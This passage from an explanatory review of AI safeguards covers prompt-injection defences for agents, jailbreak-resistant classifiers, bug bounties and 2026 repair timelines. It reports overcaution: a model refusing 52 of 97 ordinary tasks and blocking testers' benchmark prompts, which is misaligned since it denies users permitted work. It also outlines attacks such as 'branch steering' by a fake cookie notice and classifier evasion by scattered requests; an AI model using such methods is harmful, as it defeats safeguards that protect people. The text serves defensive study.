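Their solution, *multi-CaMeL*, gives agents two channels for communicating with each other. One carries instructions, and the other carries values, such as the summary, that the receiving agent's privileged model can't see. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

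The test of multi-CaMeL used a version of AgentDojo adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks on each of five models. The attack success rate averaged 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The policies were off, as in the maintenance test, so a false address sent through the second channel could still have reached the email tool, even though multi-CaMeL would have kept injected instructions away from the privileged models.

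The averages hide large differences between models. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. Training alone may now be enough for a model to resist the attacks in this benchmark, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark doesn't include the strongest attacks. Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks, perhaps because it recognised the setting as a security test.

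### Agents that work by looking at a screen

Planning in advance is hardest for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The privileged model must write its plan without information about which windows will be open or whether a website will show a cookie notice. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the plan is a program with many branches. At each branch, quarantined models describe the screen and check whether a condition holds, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

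These programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the agents kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the restriction.

The attacker can't add a branch to the program but may be able to influence which one it takes. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice. The program already has a step for closing such notices, so the quarantined model finds the fake one and the agent clicks on it, opening the attacker's website.

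A policy is little help for agents that click on a screen. A rule can restrict who receives an email, but a click might close a notice, delete a file or open a malicious page, depending on what is under the pointer. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click. They found ways to attack both checks, so the final safeguard for these agents is again a model that an attacker may be able to fool.

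## Chatbot safeguards that are repaired after new attacks

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that hosts a chatbot on its own computers can expect some attacks to succeed and plan to repair the safeguards quickly.

The company that runs a chatbot controls the model, its training and the surrounding software, but not what users type. In the usual threat model, attackers can't see the parameters, but they can send many prompts and read the answers. They want detailed help with something dangerous, such as making a chemical weapon. A *jailbreak* is a prompting technique that gets past a chatbot's safeguards, and a *universal jailbreak* works on most questions in a subject. Universal jailbreaks are the main concern because a non-expert would need reliable help with nearly every step of a long process.

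### From written rules to a trained guard

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a system in which separate models screen what goes into a chatbot and what comes out. Their team at Anthropic builds it as follows:

1. People write a *constitution*, a list of rules in plain language about what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, the rules allow explaining high-school chemistry and block advice on purifying restricted chemicals.
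2. A language model that hasn't learned to refuse writes requests covering all the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software translates and paraphrases these examples and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents further attacks.
4. The developer adds ordinary harmless requests and trains two classifiers on the mixture.
5. In use, the *input classifier* reads each request before the chatbot answers. The *output classifier* reads the answer as the chatbot writes it. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

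Each classifier can catch attacks that the other misses. For example, an attacker might try to hide a harmful answer from the output classifier by asking the chatbot to write in code, but the input classifier has learned to block such requests. In a sample of prompts from paid attackers, 14% of attacks succeeded against the chatbot's own safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers.

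When someone finds a weakness, the developer can change the rules or add the new style of attack to step 3, then generate new examples and retrain the classifiers. The chatbot itself stays the same. Sharma and colleagues repaired weaknesses this way during development, without collecting new examples by hand.

### Two months of paid attacks

To test a prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Participants knew how the system was built and learned which answers had passed, information that real attackers usually wouldn't have.

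About 183 people took an active part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 3,200 to 7,400. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as the unguarded model's, the most successful participant answered only six questions across all their reports.

Sharma and colleagues apply that 60% to a simple model of a real project. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, so it only illustrates why partial success may not be enough.

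The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a real product. Sharma and colleagues then built a less strict version to block chemical weapons content and tested it with automated attacks. The classifiers cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the chatbot by 23.7%.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes another attack on a guarded chatbot, this time in a public demonstration in February 2025. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood the attacks for five days. Over the next two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic deliberately left the classifiers unchanged during the demonstration, so it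 measured robustness, not recovery. In a real deployment, Anthropic could have used those five days to investigate accounts that kept setting off the classifiers.

### False alarms at scale

Small error rates matter for a popular chatbot. If it receives 10 million harmless requests a day, a safeguard with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would block 10,000 of them. At 0.38%, the safeguard would block 38,000, and at the prototype's 44%, it would block 4.4 million.

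False alarms also make new attacks harder to find. Suppose 100 harmful requests arrive on the same day and the guard catches 95. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, someone reviewing the 10,095 blocked requests would find 95 real attacks. The review would not include the five attacks the guard missed, which the developer most needs to see.

### What changed in 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looked for weaknesses in the 2025 design and found two. Attackers could get a harmful request past the input classifier by scattering it through innocent material. They could also have the chatbot word its answer so that it seemed harmless to the output classifier, which evaluated the answer without the request.

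These tricks made the chatbot's answers worse. One lowered Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. This difference suggests that attackers could find other versions that lower the score less.

The new design has three main changes:

- **The guard reads both sides.** An *exchange classifier* judges each part of the answer together with the request, so it can recognise coded language that the request explains.
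- **Most traffic gets only a cheap check.** A first classifier screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better, more expensive one.
- **The first check reuses the chatbot's own work.** It is a linear probe, which costs almost nothing to run because the chatbot has already computed the signals it needs.

In training, Cunningham and colleagues averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it. The probe and the larger classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than using either alone.

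The team ran the final system on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything, much like Google's dark launches of spam filters. The probe sent 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%. For every 10 million requests, the second classifier would check 550,000 and the system would refuse about 5,000. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one takes only a little computing and usually doesn't affect the user.

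The table compares four designs. A serious weakness is an attack that got the chatbot to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first row | Real traffic refused | Attempts by paid attackers | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
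| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The reduction in extra computing is large and well supported. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computing for the final system. The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. Attackers found 14 serious weaknesses in the first and last designs combined, and made 22% of their attempts on those two designs against the last. If both designs were equally weak, the last would have at most one of the 14 about 15% of the time by chance. The designs also protected different chatbots, and the questions changed between rounds.

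In about 1,736 hours, no paid attacker found a universal jailbreak for the final system. None did for the two-classifier version either, but experts outside the bounty programme later found some, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

### Learning from one example of an attack

The year before the first Constitutional Classifiers paper, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, had tested whether a developer could repair a guard after seeing very few attacks. They used six types of jailbreak and three chatbots, each with a small model screening the requests. Their best method works like this:

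1. Collect at least one successful attack of each type.
2. Ask a language model to summarise how the example works, then write similar attacks aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues generated 1,000 for each type.
3. Retrain the guard on these attacks and on ordinary harmless requests, then adjust its threshold to keep the refusal rate about the same.
4. Test it on fresh attacks of the same types, and on variants with a change that the guard hasn't seen, such as a different code.

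Repairing the safeguards with one example of each attack type cut the success rate of new attacks of the same types by a factor of more than 240, and that of unseen variants by a factor of more than 15. An attack that had worked 48% of the time would then work about 0.2% of the time, or about 3.2% if it were an unseen variant.

Much of the benefit came from the generated attacks. After retraining only on the collected examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time on average across both tests, compared with about 1.3% with 1,000 generated attacks per type. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching patterns to catch the attacks. The patterns worked well on new attacks of the same types but much less well on variants, because a pattern written for one wording can miss another.

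"Rapid" here refers to the number of examples, since the study didn't measure how long a repair takes. The study also assumes that the developer can recognise a harmful answer after the chatbot has sent it, perhaps with a check that is too slow to run on live conversations. If that check misses an attack, the developer doesn't start a repair.

The researchers chose the unseen variants in advance. Attackers who knew how the guard learned might get past it more often, and Peng and colleagues call for more research on this. By analogy with spam filters, attackers could also send fake attacks that resemble harmless requests, hoping the retrained guard will block honest users.

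Even a fast repair may come too late if a single answer can do serious harm. Peng and colleagues expect fast repair to work better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer then has time to step in.

Developers rely partly on outsiders to notice attacks. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a program that pays researchers to look for new universal jailbreaks and invites reports of ones people have seen on social media and public forums. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* argues that developers can't find and fix weaknesses at scale unless outside researchers have effective ways to report them.

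### Practising recovery in advance

A developer can also prepare a model for repair before anything goes wrong. Moskalenko (2023) tried this on an image classifier in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Resilience Optimization of Artificial Intelligence System*, using *meta-learning*, which trains a model to learn new things quickly. In outline, the training disturbs the model, lets it adapt using a few examples, and measures how well it does. It then changes the model's starting parameters to improve the next adaptation, and repeats the process with many disturbances.

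TAR, the defence for open-weight models, simulates retraining in a similar loop, but does so to make a model harder to retrain, whereas Moskalenko aims to make recovery easier.

The classifier was a standard network trained on CIFAR-10. Moskalenko attached small adjustable blocks to it and trained those, which takes less computation than retraining the whole network and helps preserve what the network has already learned. The disturbances were random errors in the stored parameters, adversarial examples, and new tasks made from CIFAR-100 images.

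| Disturbance | Compared with | Average gain in resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in stored parameters | Training with simulated faults | 5% |
| Adversarial examples | Adversarial training | 4.8% |
| New tasks | Ordinary fine-tuning of the added blocks | 4.8% |

Moskalenko measures resilience with an integral index like the one in the first section. In that section's 10-day example, a 5% gain in the index, from 0.90 to 0.945, would reduce the performance lost by 45%, from 80 point-days to 44. However, the method needs more training iterations.

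A modest gain across three different kinds of disturbance is useful for a device that faces faults as well as attacks. But the experiments used one small network and tiny images, so they provide little evidence on whether meta-learning would help a chatbot's safeguards recover from a new jailbreak.

### How the three approaches meet the conditions for resilience

None of these studies sets the error limits or the deadline that Dai and colleagues require, so the table gives the evidence on each of their four conditions rather than a pass or fail.

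| Condition | Constitutional Classifiers | Rapid response | Moskalenko's meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 4.4% of automated attacks succeeded | More than 240-fold reduction on six types | 4.8% better than adversarial training |
| New attacks, before any repair | Held for five days in public, then failed on all eight questions | Depends on the existing guard | Counts towards the index, but not reported separately |
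| Quick recovery | New rules allow retraining, but neither paper times it | Needs one example, but not timed | The main aim of the training, tested only on small images |
| Ordinary inputs | 0.05% of traffic refused in the 2026 version | Slightly more refusals | The added blocks are meant to prevent forgetting |

The second condition is the hardest for a chatbot to meet. One universal jailbreak among thousands of failed attempts barely raises the average error, but it raises the worst-case error to close to 100% until the developer finishes a repair. The worst-case error is the better measure for requests about weapons.

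### How long repairs took in 2026

The best-documented repair followed the release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) recounts that the US government learned of the researchers' report and barred foreign nationals from using the model on 12 June. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone.

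Anthropic trained a new classifier and announced it on 30 June, the day the government lifted the restriction. Users got the model back the next day, after 19 days without it. The repair took at most 18 days from the government's order. The technical work may have taken much less time, since the company and the government were also reviewing the evidence.

According to Anthropic, the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers the attack that prompted the repair, whereas Peng and colleagues also tested variants that the guard hadn't seen. The classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. The system passes blocked requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, so performance degrades gracefully, which it didn't when the whole model was suspended.

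Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration code. It regards the technique as a minor jailbreak that worked only within the *safety margin*, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution.

That margin was unusually wide for Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that independent testers couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. On one programming benchmark, it did so every time.

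In biology, Anthropic blocked almost everything at launch and then worked to reduce false alarms. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Professional work in fields such as virology still goes to the weaker model. The rules made the classifier adaptable, as Sharma and colleagues intended, but revising them carefully took several weeks.

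Developers can save time by deciding in advance which jailbreaks are urgent. Anthropic's draft scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. For the most severe cases, the company promises to start temporary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up round-the-clock monitoring of reports. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar shared rating system in November.

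### Whether repairs last

Old jailbreaks seem to stop working over time. The security company 0DIN tried known jailbreaks on successive Claude models. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The suspension cut the Fable 5 test short, so 11 is a minimum. The counts don't separate the effect of repairing particular weaknesses from the effect of Fable 5's wide safety margin.

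New jailbreaks keep appearing. Europa Press's *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reports that a security researcher got past Fable 5's filters within two days and obtained instructions for cyberattacks and chemical processes. Anthropic maintained on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for the model.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 shows the limits of repairing one attack at a time. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before release, some within hours, according to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which cites OpenAI's report on the model. OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks the institute reported, but that doesn't show how the model would fare in another round.

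Attack methods improve too. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their new design, the same institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, describes it as a more powerful attack on closed models, which had been hard to jailbreak because attackers couldn't see their parameters.

Some safeguards now take much more effort to break than others. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compared four leading models under the same conditions. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the test, while the safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. When safeguards are expensive to break, their developer has more time to notice an attack and repair them. However, a test with a fixed budget can't show what a better-funded attacker would find.
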